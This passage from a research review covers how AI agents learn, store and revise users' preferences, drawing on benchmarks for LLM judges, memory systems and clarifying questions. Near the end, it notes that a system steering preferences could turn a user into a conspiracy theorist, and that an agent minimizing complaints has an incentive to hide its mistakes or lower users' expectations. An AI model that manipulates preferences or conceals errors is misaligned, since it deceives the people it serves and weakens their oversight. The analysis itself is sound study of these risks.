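Answering questions scored lower than labeling, but both experts gave it the top rating for alerting them to distinctions they had not considered. It may be more useful early on, when people are still working out what they want. Neither method helps when every model makes the same assumption. If all six models counted strikes as protests, the researcher would never see the nurses' picket among the disputed cases.

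### Clearer rubrics and AI judges

If models disagree because the wording is unclear, a language model could rewrite the unclear parts. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five AI judges from three companies. They split each rubric into separate criteria, found the ones the judges disagreed on most, and had another model rewrite those without seeing any human ratings.

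On a collection of news summaries, rewriting the disputed criteria raised the judges' agreement with each other by 0.069 (Krippendorff's alpha). Rewriting an equal number of other criteria did little to raise it, so choosing the disputed ones made a difference. The judges' agreement with human experts showed no detectable change (−0.007, 95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On the other two collections, medical conversations and everyday dialogue, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the standards Han and Kim had set in advance.

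Rewriting a definition can end a dispute by choosing either reading, even one people don't want. If a model changed "political grievance" to "grievance against a government", AI judges would probably stop disagreeing about the nurses, but their answer would be wrong for a researcher who wants to count strikes.

LLM judges may also fail to follow a clear criterion. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 medical conversations with answers from two models and reversed the meaning of a criterion while leaving the answer unchanged, so that an answer that had passed should now fail, and vice versa. The judge correctly flipped its verdict in only 16.8% of pairs for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for Llama's.

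The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and another small model wrote the reversed criteria. Some unchanged verdicts may also be correct. For example, an answer that doesn't mention a drug fails both "recommends the drug" and "advises against the drug". But the same judge did poorly on a related test where the criterion stayed the same and the answer changed from satisfying it to violating it, flipping its verdict in 37.7% of 493 pairs.

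Newer judges seem to respond much more to a rubric's content. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had three recent Claude models grade reports on the security of simulated computer systems. Depending on the rubric, between 2% and 100% of the correct reports passed, while switching judges usually changed the result by only a few points. The researchers did not reverse any criteria, so the two studies don't directly conflict.

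Irrelevant features of a rubric can affect scores. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reports that language-model judges, including Gemma-4-31B, gave different ratings when the researchers renumbered the levels of a scale but kept the descriptions the same. Before relying on a judge, a developer could reverse one criterion and check on a few clear cases whether the verdicts change to match.

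### Letting AI write and review the definition

AI can also draft a definition before anyone has labeled a case. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) call turning a broad idea into an explicit definition "systematization". Their definitions are patterns with slots, such as "text that references [target group] and conveys [hate expression]", and each slot has a list of defined values. One version of their system used a single prompt to OpenAI's o3 model. The other had several AI agents review the literature, simulate a discussion among experts, and draft and criticize the definition.

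Two human experts, each assessing a different concept, rated the AI-drafted definitions from 1 to 5 and compared them with definitions that the researchers had adapted from published work. For clarity, all three definitions of hate-based rhetoric scored 1, while for digital empathy the single-prompt draft scored 4, the agents' draft 1 and the adapted definition 2. The AI drafts did better on fine distinctions, scoring 3 or 4 compared with 1 for the adapted definitions. With one rater per concept, these scores are only a rough guide, but they suggest that AI drafts are more useful as lists of possible edge cases than as finished definitions.

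AI review can also make an existing rubric less accurate. In the security experiment, one rubric included a check, derived from human labels, that failed any report that left out a real weakness. When a Claude model reviewed the rubric for ambiguity and gaps, it deleted that check as "vague", and the share of unanticipated omissions that the rubric caught fell from 100% to between 8% and 25%. In another rubric, the review added requirements that the task had never included, such as advice on fixing the problems, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%.

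Asgari and colleagues measured each check's contribution by dividing credit equally among the checks that a flawed report failed, so that each of three checks would get a third. They divided blame the same way when a correct report failed. Of 186 checks that AI reviews deleted, 78 had caught a flaw that no other check caught, and only two had helped fail a correct report.

They then restricted which edits were allowed. Each new version had to pass a test on labeled cases, edits could not remove checks learned from human labels, and the credit and blame scores helped identify harmful changes. Together, these restrictions kept nine of ten rubrics that had been getting worse within five points of their original quality. The restrictions would also protect a check based on a decision the user has since reversed, so the user needs a way to remove it.

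## How well do AI agents keep up when a user's rule changes?

A user can remove an outdated check from a rubric only if they know it is there. AI agents, which use language models to carry out tasks for people, often infer rules from a user's answers and corrections, and the user may never see those rules.

Suppose an email agent asks its user in March whether to notify them about a school newsletter. The user replies, "No, don't bother me with these." In June the school writes that it is closing at noon, and the agent doesn't notify the user.

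### From one answer to a standing rule

Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, describe how agents typically reuse what users tell them. The agent extracts information from past conversations, stores it, retrieves the items most similar to a new request, and gives them to a language model along with that request. Each step can lose something the agent will need later:

| Step | What the agent does | What it can lose |
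|---|---|---|
| Extract | Turns the reply into "User doesn't want notifications about school emails" | The original case, which was a newsletter |
| Store | Saves that sentence in a list of preferences | The date of the reply and the reason for it |
| Retrieve | Finds the sentence in June because it mentions school emails | The scope, because a preference can match the topic without applying |
| Apply | Sends no notification about the early closing | Any sign that the rule came from a single answer |

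Overwriting a preference loses information too, because the agent no longer has the earlier preference or the record of when it applied. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) call this "state collapse" in *EvoArena*. If the user asks for every school email during exam week and the agent replaces the March preference, it can't return to that preference when exams end.

How much accuracy an agent loses by relying on stored memories depends on its memory system. One MemSyco-Bench task checks whether agents apply a preference outside its scope, for example by writing a team report too briefly because the user likes concise writing. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 79% of these questions right when it could read the whole past conversation. It got 28% with Mem0, which extracts short facts, and 83% with A-Mem, which stores linked notes.

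Only a minority of Mem0's errors came from following the preference too far. That mistake rose only slightly, from 17% of answers to 21%. The short facts may have left out other details the answers needed.

### Changes within one conversation

Agents can also lose track of a change within a single conversation, before they store anything. Tack, Laban and Neville tested this in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), using 450 problems that have checkable answers. They worked backward from each problem to create a conversation that ended with the original request. A simulated user revealed details gradually, revised them, or moved on from a related task. In the main test, the user did each of these twice, over up to seven messages.

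These are the percentages of problems that GPT-5.5 solved:

| Conversation | Math | Database queries | Search | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole request at once | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Details revealed gradually | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Details revised | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Task switched | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| All three combined | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

All nine models in the study did worse at math, database queries and search when the user revised details, switched tasks and revealed details gradually in the same conversation. But revised details alone lowered GPT-5.5's scores by at most four percentage points, and on software it solved two more problems out of 50. Switching tasks lowered scores the most in math and database queries, and revealing details gradually lowered them the most in search. The study is therefore weak evidence that recent models ignore a correction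 when the user states it clearly.

The older GPT-5.1's score on software problems fell more after revisions, from 72% to 62%. It solved no software problems after a task switch, but Tack and colleagues explain that it tended to use up its limit of 100 tool calls per message, so the result is weak evidence of whether it understood the change.

When the researchers restated at each turn everything the user currently wanted, GPT-5.5's accuracy on database queries after a task switch rose from 65% to 75%. That was still below the 80% it reached when it received the request all at once, so the earlier parts of the conversation seem to have interfered even when the model no longer had to work out what the user wanted.

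### Changes that users only imply

Users often don't announce that something has changed. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who says they cycle to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but an agent should stop recommending it for now.

The researchers created 400 such scenarios and hid the two relevant conversations among unrelated ones, in histories of up to 150,000 tokens (short pieces of text). They tested each scenario with three separate queries, 1,200 in all. In the first, they asked directly whether the old information was still true. In the second, they wrote as if it were, for example by requesting a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. In the third, they requested practical help, such as a commuting plan for the week, without mentioning either fact.

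| System | Direct question | Question with an outdated assumption | Practical request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| CUPMem with GPT-4o-mini | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

(The first three columns average two equally large groups of scenarios.)

Models often recognized that a memory was outdated but still acted on it. In scenarios where both messages concerned the same fact, such as where the user lives, Gemini correctly answered 92% of the direct questions but only 71% of the practical requests. It must therefore have recognized the change but failed to use it in at least 21% of those scenarios, and Qwen in at least 37%.

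The low scores on questions with an outdated assumption are harder to interpret. If a user says, "Since I ride every day, plan my bike maintenance," the newest evidence is that they ride every day, and their injured leg may have healed. The test made the assumption easier to doubt by phrasing these questions as if a third person were asking about the user, but an agent that accepts the assumption isn't always careless.

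CUPMem is the researchers' own prototype. When new information arrives, it looks for older memories that the change might affect and marks them as current, outdated or uncertain. CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, but the system still failed most practical requests. It also relies on a fixed list of the kinds of facts that can change.

Agents can retrieve the new information and still answer wrongly. LightMem, another memory system, retrieved the newer evidence for about 78% of the questions with an outdated assumption, but answered 99% of those wrongly. In MemSyco-Bench, Xiang and colleagues found the same difficulty with updated preferences. A-Mem retrieved both the old and the new preference in 98.6% of cases, but the small model Qwen3-8B then answered only 24% of them correctly. With Mem0, the same model was right 53% of the time when it saw only the new preference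 and 26% when it saw both.

### When old preferences do more harm than no memory

If old preferences mislead an agent this often, it might do better with no memory. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TEPA* with simulated preferences that stayed stable, changed slightly, reversed completely and then returned. Each of the 50 runs had 40 tasks per phase.

Their system, TEPA, stores each preference as a key and a value, such as "newsletter notifications: no". It counts the observations that support the value (s) and those that contradict it (f), and estimates the preference's reliability as

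q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA drops a preference if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. For a preference with ten supporting observations, that would take 25 contradictions. A faster rule also drops a preference if fewer than 34% of recent observations support it, once there are at least three. If "recent" means the last three, two contradictions are enough. Dropped preferences go into an archive, and later evidence can bring them back.

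The version in the preference test also tried out each new preference on a few tasks before adopting it. These are the shares of tasks that each approach got right:

| Approach | During the reversal | All four phases |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every preference | 13.8% | about 67.6% |
| Keep only the latest | not reported | 68.6% |
| No memory | 83.7% | about 90.8% |
| TEPA | 87.2% | 91.0% |

(The two approximate figures follow from differences that the paper reports.)

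During the reversal, agents that kept every preference did far worse than agents with no memory, because the old preferences still matched each task's topic. The paper also compares 68.6% for keeping only the latest preference with 83.7% for no memory, but the first figure covers all phases and the second covers only the reversal. Over all phases, the gap between these two methods is about 22 points.

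Over all four phases, TEPA only tied with an agent that had no memory. It kept old preferences from doing harm, but the test showed no benefit from remembering them. This is probably because newer feedback from the current session determined the right answer, so the agent without memory had most of what it needed.

Memory helped much more when the agent had to learn from experience which software tool would work. During the reversal in that test, TEPA succeeded 95.0% of the time, compared with 30.9% for no memory and 21.0% for keeping everything in memory. TEPA failed about two tasks in 40, mostly just after the reversal, before enough contradictions had accumulated.

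Both tests used simple programs with fixed behavior instead of a language model, so they show whether the right memory was available, but a language model might ignore it, as Qwen3-8B often did in MemSyco-Bench. When a language model answered questions about changed facts in a separate test, TEPA and a system that kept only the latest fact both scored 89.0%, while a system that kept everything scored 58.3%. Simple overwriting may therefore be enough when the new fact is explicit. With a much longer history, TEPA scored 0% and the system that kept everything scored 35%, so removing old memories doesn't always help.

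### Keeping a history of changes

An agent can also keep the latest preference alongside a history of how it changed. EvoMem, a system built by Xu and colleagues, does this by recording the old and new versions of a memory whenever it changes, along with the reason and the supporting evidence. In one of their examples, a user enjoys intense hiking, avoids it after an injury, and takes up light trail walks after recovering. A record of all three stages shows why the user now prefers gentle trails.

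The researchers tested EvoMem on 505 multiple-choice questions about the changing preferences of ten simulated people. Average accuracy across eight models rose only from 47.3% to 49.0%, where guessing would give 25%. In a closer analysis, accuracy rose by 5.2 points on questions about how a preference had developed but fell slightly on questions about conflicting preferences. Before the researchers added the history, the memory contained all the evidence needed for 72.5% of the questions in that analysis, but the agent answered only 40.5% correctly. A more complete memory could therefore fix only some of the errors.

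*EvoMemState* (Xiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains from a system that also guides how the agent uses each memory. EvoMemState stores every fact with its source, date and scope, and links it to later facts that replace or contradict it. When the agent retrieves a fact, it also gets the linked ones. A small model then writes instructions on which facts apply to the request and which take priority. The researchers trained this model by rewarding guidance that improved the agent's answers.

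With Qwen3-8B, EvoMemState averaged 57.6% on MemSyco-Bench, compared with 45.4% for the best of nine other systems. It scored 48.7% without the links and 49.6% without the instructions, so both seem to help. But the same research group created EvoMemState and MemSyco-Bench, so both may reflect the group's own idea of good memory use. On LoCoMo, an older test of memory for long conversations, EvoMemState scored about the same as the best competitor (45.5% compared with 45.3%).

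### When a new case changes what an old answer meant

Most of these benchmarks test reversals, in which a new value replaces an old one. In one example from Tack and colleagues, a user looking for a restaurant changes the location from New York to Brooklyn. The agent should then stop considering the rest of New York.

The early school closing calls for a different kind of update. When the user finds out about it, they tell the agent, "You should have told me about that." They still don't want newsletters, so their answer in March was right and remains right. They may never have thought about closings before, and the new case has now settled how far the March answer extends. What the agent does next depends on what it stored:

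| What the agent now stores | Next newsletter | Next early closing |
|---|---|---|
| Only the old rule, "no school notifications" | Correctly sends no notification | Wrongly sends no notification |
| Only the new rule, "notify about school emails" | Wrongly sends a notification | Correctly sends a notification |
| Both general rules | Depends on which rule it follows | Depends on which rule it follows |
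| Both original cases and a rule that fits them | Correctly sends no notification | Correctly sends a notification |

Keeping the latest rule works for a reversal but fails here. TEPA would also have trouble, because its keys determine which answers can conflict. The two answers contradict each other if the key is "school emails", but not if the keys are "school newsletters" and "school closings". An agent would have to choose the key in March, before the user had drawn that distinction. Zhou and colleagues found that TEPA's success rate on the tool test's reversal fell from 95.0% to 77.7% when 20% of its keys were wrong. Those errors were artificial, so the figure is only a rough guide to how much a badly chosen key would reduce success.

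STALE comes closer to this case because users don't state the change, but its scenarios mostly concern new circumstances, such as a move or a broken leg that affects whether the user can cycle. The early closing instead changes how the agent should read an answer it already has. EvoArena includes preferences whose scope or conditions change, but its main results don't separate these from other changes. EvoMemState can split a category as new facts arrive and keeps the original facts, so it could represent the distinction between newsletters and closings, but its published tests don't measure how reliably it would do so.

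A direct test could give an agent the March answer and the complaint about the closing, then present it with another newsletter, another closing and a reminder about a school trip. The newsletter and closing would show whether the agent had kept both decisions, and the reminder would show whether it notices that neither decision settles the new case.

### How far simulated users limit the results

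Programs or language models wrote the conversations in all of these studies, although human experts reviewed the scenarios in STALE. Generating the conversations gives the researchers a known right answer to score against, but it leaves out users who are still making up their minds, including those whose preferences form only when they see the relevant information.

Real users also contradict themselves without changing their minds. When crowdworkers in an experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues relabeled difficult items after two weeks, they gave a different label about 26% of the time. If a user contradicted a stored preference that often by chance, at least two of any three answers would contradict it about 17% of the time. An agent that dropped a preference after two contradictions in three answers would then often discard rules the user still held. The scripted users in these benchmarks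 don't make such slips, so the results may favor systems that update quickly.

Every STALE scenario contains a change, so the benchmark doesn't penalize an agent for treating memories as outdated too readily. MemSyco-Bench shows that too much caution about using memories can lower accuracy. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash could read the full conversation, an instruction to use memory only when appropriate raised its accuracy by 31.6 points on questions where a preference conflicted with evidence. On tasks where it should have used the preference, the same instruction lowered accuracy by 13 to 21 points, depending on the memory system.

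Scripted users don't react to mistakes, either. In most of Tack and colleagues' test conversations, the user's next message was the same whatever the model had just said, and only the final answer counted. A real user might notice an error and correct it, which would make agents more accurate than these scores suggest. But users can correct only the errors they notice, and the user in the email example might hear about the early closing from another parent or might never learn that the agent had hidden the message.

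Newer models have also replaced most of those in these studies, and they may handle changes better. Even for the models tested, the scores don't measure how often an agent would be wrong in daily use, which depends on how often users' rules change. If 2% of an agent's rules became outdated each month and it missed half of those changes, about 11% of its rules would be wrong after a year unless someone corrected them.

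## When should an agent apply an earlier answer, and when should it ask again?

In March, a user tells an email agent, "Archive newsletters. I never read them." In October, a web-hosting company sends the user a newsletter. It includes an invoice below the product news, showing that the user's plan will renew in five days for $40 unless they cancel. The email is clearly a newsletter, so the rule as worded covers it. But in March, the user may not have been thinking of invoices.

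An agent that stored only "archive newsletters" has no record of what the user had in mind. It would have more to go on with a provisional rule, which is a rule inferred from a user's answers, stored with the cases behind it and open to revision:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| User's words | "Archive newsletters. I never read them." |
| Cases behind the rule | Two shop newsletters and one from a museum |
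| Date | March 3 |
| Scope, as the agent understands it | Mass emails that contain only news or offers |
| Known exceptions | None yet |

The agent records the scope separately from the user's words because the scope is the agent's own guess. The record also shows that none of the three original emails contained a bill, which is a reason to doubt that the rule fits the hosting email. If the user says that invoices should stay in the inbox, the agent can add that exception, with the hosting email as its source, and leave the rest of the rule unchanged.

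This design is an inference from how agents fail when they store a rule without its history. EvoMemState, which stores each fact with its source, date and scope, is the closest system researchers have tested, but they did not test it on a case like this.

### What a question is worth

An agent should ask when the chance that the rule does not fit, multiplied by the cost of the mistake, exceeds the cost of asking. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the user would want to cancel the hosting plan, in which case archiving the email would cost them $40. An interruption would cost them $0.50 in time and attention. The expected cost of archiving the email is 5% × $40, or $2, so the agent should ask. With these costs, it should ask unless it is at least 98.75% sure that the rule fits. For a shop newsletter with a 1% chance of containing an offer worth $1 to the user, the expected loss from archiving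 is one cent, so the agent should archive it.

The 5% is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. Language models' confidence is only a rough guide to people's doubts. If the true chance were 1%, the expected loss would be $0.40 and the question would not be worth asking.

Users can also answer carelessly. If the user would mistakenly dismiss 10% of the invoices they needed to see, asking would prevent only $1.80 of the $2 loss, but it would still be worth paying $0.50 to ask. *CAPTURE* (2026) studies agents that can't tell whether a stored preference really changed or someone tampered with it. It proves that asking at a fixed cost can beat any rule that never asks, but it does not treat this as evidence of how accurately real users answer.

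Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a more general test. The agent compares the best it can do now with the best it can expect to do after hearing the answer:

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) V(b_y) − V(b)

Here b is the agent's current belief about what the user wants, and V(b) is the expected value of the best action given that belief. Each y is a possible answer to question q, p(y) is its probability, and b_y is what the agent would believe after hearing it. The agent asks only if VoI(q) exceeds the burden of asking.

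The general test can change the decision about the invoice because the agent could also leave the email in the inbox. If glancing at an unwanted email costs the user $0.10, leaving it there has an expected cost of about $0.10, which is less than the cost of asking. The simpler test gives the right answer only when archiving and asking are the agent's only options.

Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate the probabilities in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. The researchers chose the penalty for asking a question, so the tests don't measure how much an interruption burdens a real person.

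### Rules that apply many times

One answer can settle many emails, so the agent should ask about the whole group ("Should I keep newsletters that contain an invoice?") and give the hosting email as an example. If the user gets 12 such newsletters a year, leaving them all in the inbox costs about $1.14, while asking one question that covers them all costs $0.50.

Repetition also matters when each mistake is small. If there is a 5% chance that the rule doesn't fit and each mistake costs $4, the expected loss from one email is $0.20, too little to justify a question, but over 12 emails it is $2.40. That total assumes the user never notices the mistakes. If they would notice the first one and correct the agent, the later losses would not occur, so repetition is a stronger reason to ask when the user wouldn't notice the mistakes.

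A rule can also become outdated without any unusual email to prompt a question. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that the user's wishes change, and that an outdated rule costs them $2 a month until the agent asks. If the agent checks every T months, the questions, at $0.50 each, cost $0.50/T a month, and the undetected changes cost about $0.02 × T. Checking every five months minimizes the total, at about 20 cents a month. Checking every month would cost about 52 cents a month, mostly from interruptions. If an outdated rule did four times as much harm, the agent should check twice as often.

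These calculations follow from the basic test, but the studies of asking and acting have not tested such a schedule on people's standing rules.

### Mistakes that users can undo

Archiving is easier to reverse than deleting. Suppose the agent archives the hosting email and lists it in an evening summary. If there is a 90% chance that the user would spot a mistake in time, and fixing it costs $0.20, the expected loss is:

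5% × (90% × $0.20 + 10% × $40) = $0.21

Ignoring the few seconds it takes the user to read the summary, that is less than the cost of asking, so the agent can act first and let the user correct it. If the agent had deleted the email or paid a bill that the company won't refund, spotting the mistake that evening would not help, and the expected loss would still be $2.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a system that simulates how a user might answer a question and how they might correct an action, then asks or acts depending on which has the higher net value. When simulated users could correct its answers to ambiguous questions, REVOIR made fewer requests for clarification in total, even counting the corrections, while the other methods in that comparison made more.

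REVOIR was also tested on cooking tasks where users had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% to 59% of these preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions on the same tasks, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. Giving an ordinary model more time to reason was not a substitute, since models tended to ask fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased.

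All the users in these tests were simulated. REVOIR also looks only one step ahead, so it would not count how an answer about this invoice could help with next year's invoices.

*Vision* (2026), a paper of untested proposals for proactive assistants, suggests that an agent wait instead of asking or acting when another observation might resolve its doubt. The hosting plan renews in five days, so the agent could leave the email in the inbox for two days to see whether the user opens it. The paper also recommends matching the question to what the agent doesn't know. "Do you want to see invoices?" is useful if the agent doesn't know the user's general preference. If it does, "Have you already canceled this plan?" may be more useful.

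### Preferences that direct questions miss

If the agent had asked in March whether there were any exceptions, the user would probably have said no. *ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark for agents that shop and book travel for users, calls a preference "triggered" if it forms only when the agent shows the user relevant information. For example, a runner might not have heard of carbon-fiber plates until the agent mentions a shoe that has them.

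The benchmark has 100 shopping and 100 travel scenarios, each with a simulated user. These are the average scores for two of the five models on tasks they completed, where 1 means fully satisfied:

| Kind of preference | Claude Sonnet 4.5, shopping | Claude Sonnet 4.5, travel | GPT-5.1, shopping | GPT-5.1, travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm but unstated, such as a shoe size | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
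| Flexible | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Impossible to satisfy, so the user must settle for something else | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Triggered | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.49 |

(Flexible preferences earn partial credit even when the agent fails to satisfy them.)

In shopping, triggered preferences were the hardest kind for every model, though the scenarios contain only about 35 of them. In travel, Claude did slightly better on triggered preferences than on impossible ones, although the paper describes triggered preferences as the hardest kind for every model in both domains.

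Telling models to consider their uncertainty before every action did not consistently help. Llama 3.1 70B used up its conversation limit asking questions, and its completion rate on travel tasks fell from 96% to 23%.

The simulated users' triggered preferences were scripted from the start, with instructions to reveal them only if the agent mentioned the relevant feature. The benchmark therefore assumes that direct questions can't elicit these preferences, and tests whether agents can cope with this limit.

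*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) reports a study in which 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater and were asked about ten features. For each one, participants could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Every participant needed help with at least one feature. They could then state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% after reading an explanation. No comparison group answered the same question twice without help, and the study did not check whether the new preferences lasted.

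Saracay and colleagues also tested five models on simulated shoppers who needed this kind of help. The models asked many questions but rarely explained anything, and a fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked users to confirm something they had already said. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini's product descriptions with complete ones raised the share of shoppers who ended up with the right item from 36% to 46%. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) trains models to help users form their intentions, and reports that the gains hold with real users.

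This suggests that the email agent should show the user the hosting newsletter with the invoice visible, instead of asking about exceptions in general. In the first week of a new rule, the agent could also show the few emails that least resemble the original cases. Both ideas are extrapolated from shopping, where users choose a product rather than set a rule.

### Helping someone who is still learning

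People may also need to follow a rule for a while before they know whether it suits them. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models an assistant whose user is still learning what they like. In a standard multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, a player repeatedly chooses among options ("arms") with unknown payoffs. The player must balance trying new options against repeating the best one so far.

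In the assistive version, the person suggests an option, the assistant decides which one to use, and the person experiences the result. The assistant sees only the suggestions. The email user's options might be to archive newsletters, keep them in the inbox or get a weekly summary of them.

If the user already knows the best option and only slips occasionally, the agent can use whichever option the user has suggested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the total expected loss stays finite, however long this continues. With a user who is still learning, the same strategy can fail permanently. Suppose the first weekly summary is dull, so the user suggests archiving it, and the agent archives every later one. The user never sees a better summary and so has no reason to suggest keeping one.

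Chan and colleagues simulated five kinds of learner, each choosing among four options for 50 rounds. Every round paid 1 or 0. These are the changes in total payoff compared with no assistance:

| How the simulated person chose | Assistant modeled their learning correctly | Assistant assumed they already knew |
|---|---|---|
| Best option so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeated after a win, switched after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
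| In proportion to each option's chance of being best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favored promising options they knew little about | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Used a near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

An assistant that assumed learners already knew what they wanted was worse than no help for four of the five kinds of learner. Modeling the wrong kind of learning could also do harm. The first kind of learner in the table benefited only when the assistant modeled that learner's exact strategy, and nobody knows which strategy a real email user follows.

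Chan and colleagues also tested a variant, only on simulated people, in which the assistant moved first. It learned to try out the options for the person, watch what they chose, and then take over. An email agent could similarly try weekly summaries for a month before settling on a rule.

The payoffs in this model never change, so the person is discovering a preference that already exists. This fits the reporting view better than the construction view. *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022) relaxes some of these assumptions. It studies users who learn from what a system recommends, so a bias in early recommendations also biases their later feedback. The paper proves that the system's total loss over T rounds grows no faster than about T^(1/2 + γ), where a larger γ means that the user learns more slowly. Over 10,000 rounds, the bound on the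 average loss per round is proportional to 0.01 when γ is 0, and to 0.1 when γ is 0.25. When γ is 0.5, the bound no longer guarantees that the average loss falls with more rounds.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the person's preferences change from round to round, but assumes the sequence of changes is fixed in advance. It therefore covers a user who starts a business and now needs invoices, but not one whose wishes change because of what the agent shows them.

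### How many questions users want

Users may get tired of answering questions, and they differ in how many they will accept. *PrefIx* (2026) distinguishes users who want an agent to act automatically, users who want periodic checkpoints and users who want to confirm every action. In the invoice example, someone who values uninterrupted time highly might put the cost of a question at $3. If asking would prevent an expected loss of only $2, the agent should not ask.

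Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, defined 20 preferences users might have about how an agent interacts with them, such as no questions at all or questions only at the start. They trained a model with simulated users whose preferences were drawn from 12 of the 20. The model earned a small reward if all its questions were easy to answer. It lost twice that reward for each question the user couldn't answer, and ten times that reward for each one that required extra work. Without these rewards and penalties, it asked more and more burdensome questions during training.

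The researchers then recruited 33 people with programming experience to work with the model on coding tasks. It asked questions in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the comparison models, and participants considered the number about right 79% of the time. Overall, they rated it about as highly as GPT-5 (3.75 and 3.79), although it solved fewer of the problems (71% and 85%). Some participants still complained about excessive or generic questions. The study is good evidence that people will accept more questions than these agents usually ask, at least for a coding task they are actively working on, whereas an email agent interrupts people who are doing something else.

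The effects of an interruption can also depend on when it comes, as they did in experiments from 2004 and 2008 cited in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026). The hosting invoice can wait a few hours, so the agent could save its question for the evening summary and ask it along with any others. It could also let users set a limit on questions, with an exception for large, irreversible losses. Both suggestions are inferences from this research.

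### Keeping the agent predictable

An agent that keeps revising its rules can be hard to rely on. Suppose a user knows that the agent archives every newsletter, so they check the archive for bills at the end of each month. If the agent starts leaving some bills in the inbox without telling them, it handles more emails correctly, but the user may stop checking the archive and miss the bills that still go there.

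As a precaution, an agent can treat a correction as an exception before treating it as a new rule. After the user asks to keep the hosting email, the agent can ask whether they mean only this email or all newsletters with invoices. It can also try the proposed rule on old mail and show the user the effect. "Keep newsletters that contain an invoice" might have kept 4 of the last 200 newsletters in the inbox, while "keep newsletters from companies I pay" might have kept 60. The user can then choose the narrower rule.

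Lee and Kahng's system similarly had a chatbot answer old questions again after each change to its instructions. Their experiment did not measure whether people could predict what the chatbot would do, so it is an inference that this makes the chatbot more predictable.

### How the choice of cases can steer the user

The agent also chooses which emails to ask about, which can influence the rule the user ends up with. Suppose it shows the user ten newsletters that mention an invoice. The user may decide that such emails are junk if nine of them are advertisements designed to look like bills, but may decide to keep them all if nine are real bills.

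*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when an AI system's actions can change the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first time scores −100 by his own standards, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later time scores +100. If the system maximizes Bob's total score, judging each step by the preferences he has at that step, it will convert him whenever there are three or more steps.

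Judging everything by Bob's first preferences has the opposite problem. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will try to keep him one, even if he later changes his mind. An email agent that treats the March instruction as permanent risks a milder form of this problem. An agent that learns to minimize complaints has an incentive to hide its mistakes or lower the user's expectations.

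Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found problems with all of them. One of the most cautious accepts only behavior that every possible version of the person would consider at least as good as having no system. In some of their examples, no action meets that standard.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that asking people about their preferences influences them, so developers should limit that influence. Their argument is conceptual, but experiments on question order and on AI-suggested labels support its premise. *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* (2022) offers a possible safeguard, which is to vary what a system shows people. In its mathematical model, people's tastes adapt to what they are shown, and variety helps prevent "rabbit holes" that are hard to leave.

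The email agent could add variety by including a few randomly chosen newsletters with the ones it selects. It could also hide its own prediction until the user has answered. Researchers have not tested whether these steps prevent steering when an agent learns a user's standing rules. A fair test would show different selections of emails to randomly chosen groups of users, then compare their rules a month later.

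The sweater study suggests that people often need examples to form a preference at all, so showing none would not solve the problem. The agent can at least record which emails it showed the user before each answer. If the user later wonders why they decided to archive invoices, they can look at those emails, ask for a different selection and decide again.
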